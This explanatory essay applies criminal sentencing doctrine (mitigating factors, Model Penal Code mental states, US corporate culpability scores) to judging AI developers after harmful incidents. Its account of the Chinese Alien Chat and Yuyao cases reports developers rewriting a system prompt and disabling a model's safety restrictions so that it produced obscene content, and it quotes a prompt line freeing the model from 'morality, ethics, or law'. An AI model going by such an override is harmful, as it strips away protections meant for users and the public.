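# Mitigating Factors in Sentencing as a Model for Judging AI Developers After a Harmful Incident

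## What are mitigating factors, and how do they differ from a defence?

A mitigating factor is a fact that reduces the penalty or the degree of blame for a wrong without removing liability. Judges consider such facts mostly at sentencing, after guilt has been decided. For example, the offender may have been nineteen or confessed the next morning. An aggravating factor increases the penalty or the degree of blame. The law review article *Mitigation and Aggravation* (2014) gives a criminal record and breach of trust as common examples of aggravation, and a minor role and cooperation with the authorities as widely accepted grounds for mitigation.

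After an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done harm, somebody also has to judge the companies and people behind it. That could be a criminal court, but it could just as easily be a regulator, a civil jury or a prosecutor still deciding whether there is a case. The criminal courts' approach is worth studying because they have had a lot of practice at grading blame.

### Liability, defence and mitigation

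A court decides first whether the accused committed the act, then whether a defence removes liability, and only then how much blame remains. Take a man who drives the getaway car in a robbery because the robbers threatened him. He may deny that he was the driver, or admit it and plead duress. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, that plea succeeds only if "a person of reasonable firmness" would have been unable to resist the threat. If it succeeds, he goes free. If the threat was real but too mild to meet that test, the court convicts him but can treat the threat as a reason for a shorter sentence. The US Sentencing Guidelines have a provision for this situation, coercion or duress "not amounting to a complete defense".

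Husak (1998), in *Partial Defenses*, takes both provisions as evidence that defences and mitigating factors often differ only in strength. Lawyers divide defences into justifications, such as self-defence, and excuses, such as insanity, and usually treat both as all or nothing. But the philosopher J. L. Austin observed in the 1950s that "few excuses get us out of it completely", and Andrew Ashworth, a leading English writer on sentencing, once described mitigating circumstances as "almost defenses". The idea fits the getaway driver well, but it doesn't fit every defence or mitigating factor. The defence "it wasn't me" is either true or false, so it has no weaker version. A confession can mitigate a sentence, but it isn't a weaker form of a defence, because no legal system has a defence of having confessed.

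Scholars disagree about whether offenders have a right to mitigation. A court must acquit a defendant who makes out a defence, whereas mitigation looks more like a favour. According to the sentencing scholar D. A. Thomas, offenders are not entitled to credit for mitigating factors, and a judge may withhold it to deter others. Husak answers that a judge who disregards a partial defence punishes the offender out of proportion to the offence. He sees no principled reason why partial defences should be discretionary when complete ones are not. His argument seems right for facts that bear on blame, like the threat to the driver, but it is much less persuasive for the many facts that support leniency on other grounds.

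### Culpability and harm

Section 63 of England's Sentencing Act 2020, under *Provisions applying to sentencing courts generally*, requires a court assessing the seriousness of an offence to consider the offender's culpability and any harm that the offence caused, was intended to cause or "might foreseeably have caused". The last phrase allows a court to count foreseeable harm that never happened. Culpability means how blameworthy the offender is, according to the Sentencing Council's *About sentencing guidelines*. The Council writes the guidelines that courts in England and Wales must follow unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

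Section 63 leaves open how the two should combine. The guidelines for particular offences fill that in, usually with a grid. The Sentencing Council's *Blackmail* guideline, in force since April 2025, has these starting points for a prison sentence:

| | High culpability | Medium culpability | Lower culpability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious harm | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Substantial harm | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
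| Limited harm | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |

Sophisticated planning or the deliberate targeting of a particularly vulnerable victim points to the first column, and involvement through coercion or exploitation points to the last. The grid is symmetrical, so a drop in culpability lowers the starting point by as much as an equivalent drop in harm. For example, a highly culpable blackmailer who did little harm starts at two years, and so does one who did grave harm but took part under coercion.

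The court turns to the longer list of aggravating and mitigating factors only after fixing the starting point, and the Council repeatedly warns against counting any factor twice. If coercion has already lowered the starting point by putting an offender in the right-hand column, the court cannot use it to reduce the sentence again at the next step.

Harm and culpability are assessed separately because two parties can cause the same harm and differ in how much they are to blame. Suppose two companies release AI models that cause identical power cuts. One had read test results predicting the failure and released its model anyway, while the other had run every test its engineers could think of. The first company is far more culpable, but a judge who considered only the power cuts would have no basis for treating the two differently.

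### Three kinds of mitigating factor

Some mitigating factors concern the offence, some the offender, and some what the offender did afterwards. These distinctions matter because the reasons for mitigation differ, and a factor is worth applying in a new setting only if the reason for it also applies there.

A minor role and low awareness of what was going on are common mitigating factors about the offence, and both reduce culpability directly. The classic account of why they should comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. His essay *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, collected in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), asks why the law excuses anybody. Jeremy Bentham had answered that punishing people who acted in ignorance or without control causes useless suffering, because the threat of punishment could not have stopped them. Hart pointed out that this doesn't follow, since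 punishing them might still deter others, including people who now take a chance on faking an excuse. If we would still refuse to punish them, our reason must be something other than efficiency.

Hart's own reason was fairness to the individual. He described criminal law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what punishment an act carries before deciding whether to do it. Punishment is fair only to those who had that choice. Stewart (1999), in *Legality and Morality in H.L.A. Hart's Theory of Criminal Law*, states this as a limit on the state, which may not use a person for society's benefit unless that person "could have avoided doing what he did". Some people have a better chance to avoid wrongdoing than others. A junior gang member who half understood the plan had some chance to walk away, but a poorer one than the man who drew it up. Fault therefore matters to the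 amount of punishment as well as to liability, and Stewart notes that Hart traced its significance for both.

Andrew von Hirsch, who wrote *Proportionate Sentencing* (2005) with Ashworth, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. On this view, punishment expresses blame. A fine and a tax both take money, but only the fine expresses disapproval. Von Hirsch therefore argues in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing* that the severity of a sentence conveys how strongly the court condemns the conduct. Giving the junior member the ringleader's sentence would wrongly declare the two equally bad. Proportionality in this sense is mainly about ranking. Von Hirsch concedes that nobody can identify the one correct number of months for a robbery, but insists that once a legal system has fixed its scale, it must treat equally blameworthy conduct alike.

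Youth and a good record are factors about the offender, often called personal mitigation. Personal mitigation is important in many sentencing decisions, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *Mitigation*. The Sentencing Council observes that adults between about 18 and 25 are still developing neurologically and may be less able to weigh consequences or control their impulses. Hart's reasoning therefore applies to them too, because they found it harder than others to keep to the law.

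It is harder to explain why a clean record should count as mitigation. A burglary does the same damage, and may involve just as much planning, whether it is the burglar's first or fifth. Von Hirsch defends a modest reduction in sentence as a concession to human frailty. A first offender's inhibitions seem to have worked until now, so the court shows some sympathy for the lapse, but it stops doing so if the person keeps offending. The Sentencing Council also gives a different reason, that first offenders are less likely to offend again. Von Hirsch would give that reason little weight. If two people commit equally serious crimes and one gets a longer sentence because of a prediction about reoffending, the court treats that person as more to blame even though their conduct was no worse.

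Later conduct, such as confessing or repairing the damage, can also be mitigating, but it does not reduce blame for the offence. Husak assumes that nothing after an offence can affect what the offender deserves for committing it, and applies this to *United States v. Lieberman* (1992), in which a federal appeals court gave mitigating weight to an offender's extraordinary efforts at restitution. The offence itself stays the same even if confession shows remorse and remorse shows a better person.

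The better reasons are practical. A guilty plea saves prosecutors and courts time. Repair helps the victim, and section 57 of the Sentencing Act 2020 lists reparation among the five purposes a court must consider when sentencing an adult, alongside punishment, the reduction of crime, rehabilitation and public protection. Hart's theory can also support a discount. Gardner (2008) explains in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility* that Hart separated the question of why a society punishes from that of whom it may punish. Hart answered the first by pointing to the reduction of future wrongdoing. A discount that encourages offenders to come forward can serve that aim without implying that the offence was less serious.

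English practice partly follows this distinction. In its 2018 draft of the General guideline, the Sentencing Council told courts to leave the plea out of their initial assessment of harm and culpability, and the version now in force keeps that rule. Remorse that the court finds genuine can reduce the sentence at a later stage, but a lack of remorse should never increase it. English law as a whole, however, does not follow one theory. Ashworth argues in *Prisons, Proportionality and Recent Penal History* that when Parliament first enacted the five purposes of sentencing in 2003, it took away the priority that proportionality was supposed to have. A judge today can give credit for repair without deciding whether the offender has become less blameworthy or has merely done something useful.

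Anyone judging an AI company needs to be clear about whether a mitigating factor reduces the company's blame or only its penalty. A developer that reports an incident promptly and compensates the victims may well earn a smaller penalty, but it is no less to blame for releasing the system.

### Where an AI developer's blame is graded

Leniency can enter long before a sentence and long after it. *Extralegal Punishment Factors* describes how apology, remorse and past good deeds can count wherever an official has discretion, from the choice of charge to the decision on clemency. For AI developers, five settings matter most:

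- **Charging decisions.** After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the backup driver, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts.
- **Criminal sentences.** A judge fixes the penalty after conviction, and for companies in US federal courts a points total called the culpability score sets the range of the fine.
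- **Regulatory fines.** A regulator that may fine a company up to some maximum has to choose a figure below it, and commonly considers whether the breach was deliberate and what the company did to limit the damage.
- **Settlements.** The delivery company UPS paid $40 million to settle allegations about shipments for illegal online pharmacies, whereas FedEx fought similar charges until the US Department of Justice dropped them four days into the trial.
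- **Punitive damages.** In some countries, notably the United States, a civil jury may add a sum on top of compensation in order to punish, and its size depends heavily on how reprehensible the conduct was.

Most of these cases need a more precise term than "the company". The *developer* trains or substantially modifies an AI model. The *deployer* builds a model into a product or service and offers it to others. The *operator* runs or supervises the system at the time of the incident, as the backup driver did in Tempe. The *user* gives the system instructions or relies on its output. For example, a laboratory might train a model (developer), a software firm turn it into a booking assistant (deployer), a clinic's night manager supervise it (operator) and a patient type in a request (user). One company often fills several of these roles. Statutes do not always use the terms this way. In the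 EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is someone who uses a system under their own authority, and "operator" is an umbrella term that includes providers, deployers and importers.

### Sentencing as a precedent

Sentencing can be a precedent for AI incidents in the everyday sense of a model that people follow by analogy, adjusting for the differences. Lawyers normally use "precedent" to mean an earlier ruling that later courts must follow, and sentencing can't be that here because no sentencing guideline binds a regulator or a civil jury.

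English judges already reason by analogy within the criminal law. When an offence has no guideline of its own, the Sentencing Council directs them to guidelines for analogous offences and tells them to allow for differences in the maximum sentence and the elements of the offence. This instruction is in the General guideline, which covers organisations as well as adult offenders. So an English court sentencing a company for a new offence involving AI would have a method to follow, even with no earlier case like it.

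Outside the criminal courts, the analogy with sentencing is stronger when a payment expresses condemnation, which is what von Hirsch says separates a fine from a tax. Punitive damages and most regulatory fines condemn the defendant, so it is unjust for them to be out of proportion to blame. The analogy is weaker for a settlement, which is partly a payment to end a dispute and may involve no admission by the company. Ordinary compensation is based on the victim's loss, so it has little need for degrees of blame.

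The analogy also does not depend on fault being a condition of liability. Hart discusses strict liability offences, such as selling adulterated milk, which require no proof of fault. A seller who took proper care is still guilty, but the court can fine that seller less than one who watered the milk. Similarly, if a law held AI developers liable for certain harms whatever precautions they had taken, those precautions would not be a defence but could still count in mitigation.

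## What did the developer intend, know or ignore?

In the earlier example, two companies' models caused identical power cuts, but only one company had read test results predicting the failure. Criminal law has precise terms for such differences. The mental state an offence requires is its *mens rea*, and section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* defines the main kinds. Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains that many American legislatures have adopted the Code in whole or in part. New Jersey, for example, has enacted nearly identical definitions.

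### The four grades of mental state

The Code has four grades of culpability, from most to least serious: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The test for each grade varies slightly depending on whether the offence concerns an act, the surrounding circumstances or a result. In AI incidents, the result usually matters most.

A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not they want it. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the result. A negligent person should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

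The grades matter at sentencing as well as at trial. Under the Code, proof of a higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. A court can therefore convict someone of an offence that requires only recklessness even if they injured the victim on purpose, and the conviction alone doesn't show how much the offender is to blame.

### One release, four states of knowledge

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose AI model. A user with a grudge asks it how to make a colleague's brakes fail and follows the answer. The colleague crashes and breaks her back. The user is plainly guilty. How much blame the company deserves depends on what it wanted and what it knew on the day of release. The table varies only those two things.

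| Grade | The company's state of mind | What its files contain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wanted people to get hurt | A plan to sell the model to customers who want to injure somebody |
| Knowledge | It was practically certain that people would get hurt | Logs from a trial in which several users injured people with the model's help, and a forecast of more injuries after release |
| Recklessness | It knew of a serious risk and had no good reason to take it | A test report showing that the model explains sabotage on request, a warning from the safety team, and approval to release anyway |
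| Negligence | It never noticed a risk that any competent developer would have noticed | No tests for requests of this kind |

Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires awareness of the risk. A test report proves awareness only if someone with a say in the release read it. If the people who approved the release never opened the report, they did not consciously disregard its findings, though they may have been grossly negligent in not opening it. Emails and meeting notes can therefore matter as much as the test results, because they can show who read the report.

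The difference between recklessness and knowledge is how probable the harm was, and test results seldom establish a high enough probability. They show what the model will do if somebody asks, but not that somebody will ask and then act on the answer. The trial logs come much closer to establishing knowledge. Purpose depends on what the company wanted, so it requires a different kind of evidence. A company that would have been relieved if nobody got hurt did not act with the purpose of causing injury, however likely injury was. At the other end of the scale, a company that ran sensible tests, fixed the problems it found and was then surprised by a wholly new trick fits none of the four grades.

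This scheme is awkward because a developer that tests its model carefully and releases it despite the risks it finds creates evidence of its own recklessness, while one that tests nothing may be able to claim it was merely negligent.

### Wilful blindness

The doctrine of wilful blindness partly closes this loophole. It treats a person who suspects something is true and deliberately avoids finding out as if they knew it. The Code doesn't use the term, but section 2.02(7) has a similar rule, under which a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it doesn't.

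Suppose the head of product hears from testers that the model seems willing to explain how to sabotage a car, and she cancels the remaining tests so that nobody will write the problem down. If she was aware of a high probability that the model gives such answers, under the Code she knew that it does. That conclusion doesn't depend on the cancellation, but the cancellation would make it very hard for her to claim that she believed the model was safe.

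Wilful blindness therefore belongs with knowledge on the scale of blame. Section 2.02(7) covers existing facts, such as how the model behaves, but not future results, such as an injury. Knowingly causing an injury still requires practical certainty that it will happen, so the head of product would more likely be reckless about the crash than guilty of causing it knowingly. The doctrine also doesn't cover a company that was too incurious to suspect anything.

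### Recklessness in court: the Pinto and the dogs

In the best-known attempt to convict a manufacturer of reckless homicide, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that Ford's executives knew about the design flaw and consciously disregarded the danger to save money. A jury acquitted the company in 1980. Just Security infers that the jurors did not think knowledge and inaction amounted to criminal recklessness. That may be right, but juries don't give reasons, and these jurors may have doubted that Ford knew as much as the prosecutors alleged. The case still shows that prosecutors can bring such a charge against a manufacturer, although they declined to charge the car company after the Tempe crash.

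The warnings were much harder to dispute in *People v. Knoller*. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large Presa Canario dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People told her that the dogs had killed livestock and advised her to muzzle and train them. The dogs threatened people or other dogs, or were out of control, about 30 times, and once a dog bit a neighbour. Knoller admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them, but she kept walking them through the building without muzzles. Eventually they killed a neighbour in the hallway.

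The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, and the courts then disagreed about what she had to have known. Second-degree murder in California doesn't require an intent to kill, because "implied malice" is enough. The trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder charge, reasoning that the charge required her to have known of a high probability that somebody would die. The Court of Appeal reversed that order and held that conscious disregard of a risk of serious bodily injury was enough. In 2007 the California Supreme Court chose a test between the two, which requires awareness of "engaging in conduct that endangers the life of another". It sent the case back, and the trial court reinstated the murder conviction the following year.

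Implied malice resembles an extreme form of recklessness, though it isn't one of the Code's four grades. The case is useful for AI because Knoller knew that these dogs kept attacking and that she couldn't stop them, even though she didn't know which neighbour they would attack or when. The closest equivalent would be a developer that had a file of 30 incidents in which its model had helped users endanger people, and decided to change nothing.

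Just Security suggests that a developer might face charges if it had repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and still rejected feasible, widely recognised safeguards. Those facts would put a developer in serious trouble, but charges may not require quite so much. The test in *Knoller* requires awareness of danger to life and doesn't mention imminence.

### Helping with somebody else's crime

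A prosecutor could accuse the company of aiding the user's assault, rather than of an offence of its own such as recklessly causing injury. Aiding is usually harder to prove, because American law generally requires an accomplice to intend that the crime succeed, so a company could be reckless about the risk of an assault without being an accomplice to it.

Prosecutors could show that Backpage, a classified advertising website, deliberately helped advertisers sell sex. The US Department of Justice seized the site in 2018 and charged seven people involved in creating and running it. The charges included facilitating prostitution under the Travel Act, which requires an intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. According to the indictment, staff removed explicit sex-for-money language from advertisements before publishing them, and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderators.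 The company also limited how many alerts went to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 a jury convicted three more officers, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, whom it found guilty only of money laundering.

In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx with distributing controlled substances for illegal online pharmacies. The indictment alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned FedEx about such pharmacies, and that it kept shipping for them even after learning that owners and operators had been arrested and convicted. Before the trial, Judge Charles Breyer reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution. He also asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular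 contact with FedEx but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. The Department soon dropped the case without explaining why.

Just Security identifies three differences between the Backpage and FedEx cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and how far the company had built its business around them. Backpage edited individual advertisements in ways that helped only people selling something illegal, while FedEx delivered parcels for everybody. By the same reasoning, an AI company that taught customers to phrase requests so they got past its safety filter would look like Backpage. One that sold a general-purpose model to anyone, knowing that a few would abuse it, would look more like FedEx. The comparison is sensible, but the FedEx case is weak authority for the idea that knowledge and indifference are never enough, because no court ruled on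 the point.

*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) is better authority, although it was a civil case. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies because aiding and abetting required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and providing a generic service that terrorists also used didn't meet that standard.

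In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, announced in a speech in Wyoming that the Department would stop charging developers of decentralised trading platforms with unlicensed money transmission (Fallon, McNeily and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute*). He said that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. That statement seems to protect software developers in a similar way, but it is broader than the policy he was announcing.

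WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025) describes a further limit that Galeotti reaffirmed for digital-asset cases. The Department would not charge regulatory violations as crimes unless the defendant knew of the specific legal requirement and wilfully broke it. The Model Penal Code usually requires much less, because under the Code a person who knows the relevant facts normally acts wilfully even if they do not know they are committing an offence.

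Galeotti also said that the law is "technology neutral", and Just Security concludes that federal charges against AI developers are now less likely without clear evidence of criminal intent. But a speech about charging policy doesn't bind courts or state prosecutors, and Florida has opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI. The speech also leaves much room to argue about when a tool is neutral.

### The Alien Chat convictions

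Chinese courts have already convicted developers whose tools they found to be far from neutral. Two defendants built Alien Chat, a companion chatbot, on a foreign large language model and ran it as a paid app. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene material for profit. Both appealed. In a final judgment on 3 December 2026, the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to producing *and disseminating* such material but kept the sentences the same, according to Liu (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*.

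The most striking evidence of intent was the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before users type anything. The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the prompt listed "explicit sexual content" among the things to expect. ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* quotes another line that allowed the model to be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The developers had a process for reviewing the characters' background stories, but not the conversations.

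The Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026) reports the trial court's other findings. The court found that the defendants had set out to make money from an app that could produce obscene content, and had rewritten the system prompt to get past the model's moral restrictions. They promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote them. About 24,000 of its 116,000 registered users paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees. Of 12,495 chat segments sampled from 150 paying users, 3,618 (29%) were obscene, and these involved 141 of the users.

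Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, had two main answers. One was that the prompt was meant to make the chatbot more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. Even if that were true, it would only help show that producing sexual content wasn't the developer's purpose. A developer who tells a model to expect explicit sexual content could still be practically certain of getting some, which the Model Penal Code treats as knowledge.

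Zhou's other answer was that the foreign models of the time tended to produce pornographic replies anyway. That is an argument about causation. It might show that the prompt made little difference to the output, but the prompt would still be good evidence of what the developer wanted. The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 while it considered expert evidence on the issue.

There was also a dispute about whether the developers had produced any obscene material. Prosecutors first charged them with disseminating it, the trial court convicted them of producing it, and the appeal court settled on both offences. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the developers had provided a tool and at most helped users to generate the content. Yan also questioned punishing them for helping when nobody had charged the users.

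Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a case in which a court in Yuyao, in eastern China, rejected a similar argument. Six defendants had disabled a model's safety restrictions and sold access to a service that generated sexual chats and images. They pointed out that the users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. It gave them prison sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

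The service in the Yuyao case produced more than 370,000 still images but took only about $24,000 in fees. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that courts should punish mass production and wide distribution severely but discount totals that are high merely because AI makes images so easily. A count of outputs can therefore be a poor measure of culpability, even if the developer clearly intended the kind of output that the model produced.

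### Knowing that something could go wrong

Most AI developers are in a less clear position than the defendants in those cases. They know a capable model might help somebody do serious harm, but not who will do it or how. It is not obvious whether a developer with that general awareness is reckless to release the model.

The argument that it is reckless starts with the Code's wording. The risk must be of the harmful result, such as injury to a person, but the definition doesn't require the offender to foresee the victim or the method. Someone who drops bricks from a roof into a busy street can be reckless without knowing who is walking below. *Knoller* supports this reading. A developer that expects its model to help an unidentified person commit a violent crime seems to be aware of this kind of risk.

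A statistical forecast of injuries can't be enough on its own to put a company in the second-highest grade of blame, causing harm knowingly. Suppose that one user in ten million will injure somebody with the model's help. With a hundred million users, the company should expect about ten injuries and can be practically certain of at least one. But a large carmaker is equally certain that people will die in its cars, and hardly anyone thinks that selling cars is knowing homicide.

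A developer who knew of a risk wasn't necessarily reckless, because recklessness requires an *unjustifiable* risk. A surgeon may know that one patient in twenty dies during a certain operation, but operating isn't reckless if the patient would probably die without it. The Code directs courts to consider the nature and purpose of the conduct, so they can weigh a model's benefits, such as helping doctors or catching software flaws. Precautions also help the developer's case, because they reduce the risk and make the remaining risk easier to justify. This fits Just Security's prediction that awareness of generalised risks is unlikely to lead to criminal liability.

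However, the benefits of a model as a whole can't justify every risk that its developer takes in releasing it. If two more weeks of work would have stopped the model from explaining how to sabotage brakes, the developer's choice was between releasing it then and releasing it two weeks later. The only benefit that counts is therefore having the model two weeks earlier, which will rarely justify a serious risk of injury.

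This also explains why specific knowledge matters so much. A developer can act on a report that its model explains brake sabotage in half of all attempts, whereas a warning that "the model could be misused" doesn't identify anything to fix. A developer that ignores such a specific report will struggle to show that the risk was justified. One that knew only of a general risk has a better case if it looked for specific dangers and dealt with the ones it found. Even if a court still thought the release reckless, that effort should count in mitigation.

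A developer that knows models like its own can be dangerous and chooses not to test for the danger has a weaker case for mitigation. It may never have suspected a specific problem, so wilful blindness won't necessarily apply. But it knows of a serious risk and takes it without finding out how large it is, which is closer to recklessness than to negligence.

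## How do courts measure the blame of a company?

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness describe a person's state of mind, but a company can act only through people. American federal law generally makes a company guilty of crimes its employees commit on its behalf, so a conviction doesn't show whether the fault lay with one salesman or the whole board. Judges account for that difference when they set the fine, and since 1991 they have had a formula for doing so in Chapter Eight of the US Sentencing Guidelines, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) sets out in full. Roughly, the court sets a base fine for the offence and multiplies it by a number that depends on the company's culpability.

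### The base fine

Suppose an AI company with 6,000 employees sells hospitals a model that reads X-rays. Its sales staff tell the hospitals the model has passed safety tests that nobody ran, and a court convicts the company of fraud.

The court begins with the base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a dollar figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain from the offence, and the loss the offence caused. If the table amount is $10 million, the company made $12 million and the hospitals lost $20 million, the base fine is $20 million.

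The loss counts only to the extent that the company caused it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The sales staff lied on purpose, so it counts here. If an offence caused the same loss through negligence, the base fine would drop to $12 million. Whether a company was reckless or negligent can therefore affect the fine before the court considers its overall culpability.

Gain includes money saved. The U.S. Sentencing Commission gives the example of a defence contractor that skips required product tests. The contractor's gain is what the tests would have cost. If an AI developer committed a similar fraud about its own testing, its gain would also be the money it saved.

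### The culpability score

Every company starts with a culpability score of 5. The court then adds and subtracts points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Senior involvement in the offence, or widespread tolerance of it | +1 to +5, depending on the number of employees |
| Earlier findings of similar misconduct | +1 if within ten years, +2 if within five |
| Breach of a court order or of probation | +1 or +2 |
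| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
| Effective compliance and ethics programme | −3 |
| Prompt self-reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −5 |
| Full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility only | −2 |
| Acceptance of responsibility only | −1 |

Only one of the last three rows can apply. To get the five points, the company must report the offence reasonably soon after discovering it and before an investigation or exposure is imminent. Its cooperation must be thorough enough for investigators to work out what happened and who was responsible.

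Senior involvement can add as many points as prompt self-reporting takes away. It covers executives who took part in the offence, knew of it and did nothing reasonable to stop it, or were "willfully ignorant" of it. An executive is wilfully ignorant if she failed to investigate circumstances she knew about that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. Unlike wilful blindness, this doesn't require her to have suspected anything. The court could add points if the X-ray company's head of product knew that the sales team was citing tests her engineers had no record of, but never asked about them, even if she honestly assumed there was some explanation.

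The number of points depends on the company's size. Senior involvement adds 5 points at a company with at least 5,000 employees, 4 at one with at least 1,000 and 3 at one with at least 200. The Commission reasons that management becomes more professional as organisations grow, so misconduct by managers is increasingly a breach of trust. This works badly for AI companies, some of which have great influence and few staff. A laboratory with 900 employees would get two points fewer than the X-ray company for the same failure by the same kind of executive. A company could also lower its score by replacing most of its staff with AI agents.

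### When a company loses credit for its programme

A compliance programme is a company's internal system for preventing and detecting crime by its own people. Having an effective one at the time of the offence takes three points off the company's culpability score, but the company can lose this reduction in several ways.

A company that learns of an offence and unreasonably delays reporting it gets no credit for its compliance programme. It also normally gets none if a senior executive or anyone responsible for the programme took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. If the person involved was a less senior manager with substantial authority, the court presumes that the programme was ineffective unless the company proves otherwise.

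There is a way back for a company whose executives were involved. It can keep the credit if all of the following are true:

- the staff who run the programme report directly to the board or one of its committees;
- the programme detected the offence before outsiders did or were likely to;
- the company promptly reported it;
- none of the staff who run the programme were involved.

These conditions seem well chosen, because when the offender is an executive, a compliance officer who reports only to other executives is poorly placed to act.

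### The fine

The score determines two multipliers, which the court applies to the base fine to get the bottom and top of the range. At a score of 5 they are 1 and 2. They rise to 2 and 4 at a score of 10 or more, and fall to 0.05 and 0.20 at a score of 0 or less. The X-ray company, with its base fine of $20 million, could therefore face very different fines for the same fraud:

| Facts | Score | Range of the fine |
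|---|---|---|
| Senior wilful ignorance, no credit | 10 | $40–80 million |
| Senior wilful ignorance, full self-reporting credit | 5 | $20–40 million |
| No senior involvement, no credit | 5 | $20–40 million |
| No senior involvement, programme credit only | 2 | $8–16 million |
| No senior involvement, both credits | −3 | $1–4 million |

The minimum fine for the most culpable version of the company is 40 times the minimum for the least culpable version, and the maximum is 20 times as high, even though the hospitals lost the same amount in each case. Few legal formulas give so much weight to anything other than harm.

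The second and third rows have the same score for different reasons. In one, the head of product ignored the signs of fraud and the company later confessed. In the other, nobody senior had reason to suspect anything, and the company did nothing afterwards to earn credit. If later conduct reduces the penalty rather than the blame, the first company is more to blame even though both face the same range. The culpability score therefore partly measures culpability and partly rewards later conduct. A regulator who borrowed it for AI incidents would do well to record the score both before and after the self-reporting credit, so that nobody reads a reduction for confessing as a finding that the company had been careful.

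The court then chooses a fine within the range, considering, among other things, whether the victims were vulnerable and whether the offence caused or threatened nonmonetary harm, such as loss of life. It adds any profit from the offence that the company hasn't repaid, and it deals with compensation for victims separately. The fine can't exceed the statutory maximum. The judge must also consider the general purposes of sentencing, and may conclude that a fine outside the range serves them better. If a company operated mainly for a criminal purpose, the court skips the score and sets a fine large enough to take everything the company owns.

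### Changes in 2025 and 2026, and offences without a score

The edition of the Guidelines that took effect on 1 November 2026 raised the amounts in the base fine table to allow for inflation but did not change the culpability score or the multipliers. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the highest amount rose from $150 million to $200 million. The table amount of $20 million now applies to an offence at level 29 on the Commission's scale of seriousness, instead of level 30. Courts must use the old table for offences committed before the change, so the new amounts will affect few cases for some years.

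A change from the year before may matter more to AI companies. In November 2025, when the Commission abolished formal "departures" from the Guidelines, it deleted Chapter Eight's separate policy statements on offences that risked death or injury or threatened national security. A judge can still consider such dangers when choosing a fine within the range or weighing the general purposes of sentencing, but Chapter Eight now gives less specific guidance on the harms that people fear most from AI.

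The formula also covers only certain offences, including fraud, bribery, price-fixing, money laundering and tax crimes. It excludes environmental offences, homicide and assault. If a federal court convicted a developer of manslaughter because its model had contributed to a death, the judge would normally have to set the fine under the general sentencing statutes, without a culpability score. So even in the federal courts, Chapter Eight is only an analogy for the gravest AI incidents.

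### Thirty years of results

The Commission hoped that the prospect of a smaller fine would persuade companies to police themselves. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reviewed the 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced in the guidelines' first thirty years. Only 11 of them received the reduction for an effective compliance programme. Another 1.5% received the five-point reduction for reporting themselves, and 89.6% had no compliance programme.

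The figures include only companies that a court sentenced, so they don't show whether compliance programmes work. Suppose employees commit similar frauds at a hundred companies, half of which have good programmes. The good programmes catch the fraud early, the companies report it, and prosecutors settle with nearly all of them or decline to charge. The courts then sentence the other fifty and perhaps one or two of the first group. The court records would therefore include hardly any companies with good programmes, however well the programmes had worked. Crimes that a programme prevented wouldn't appear in the records either.

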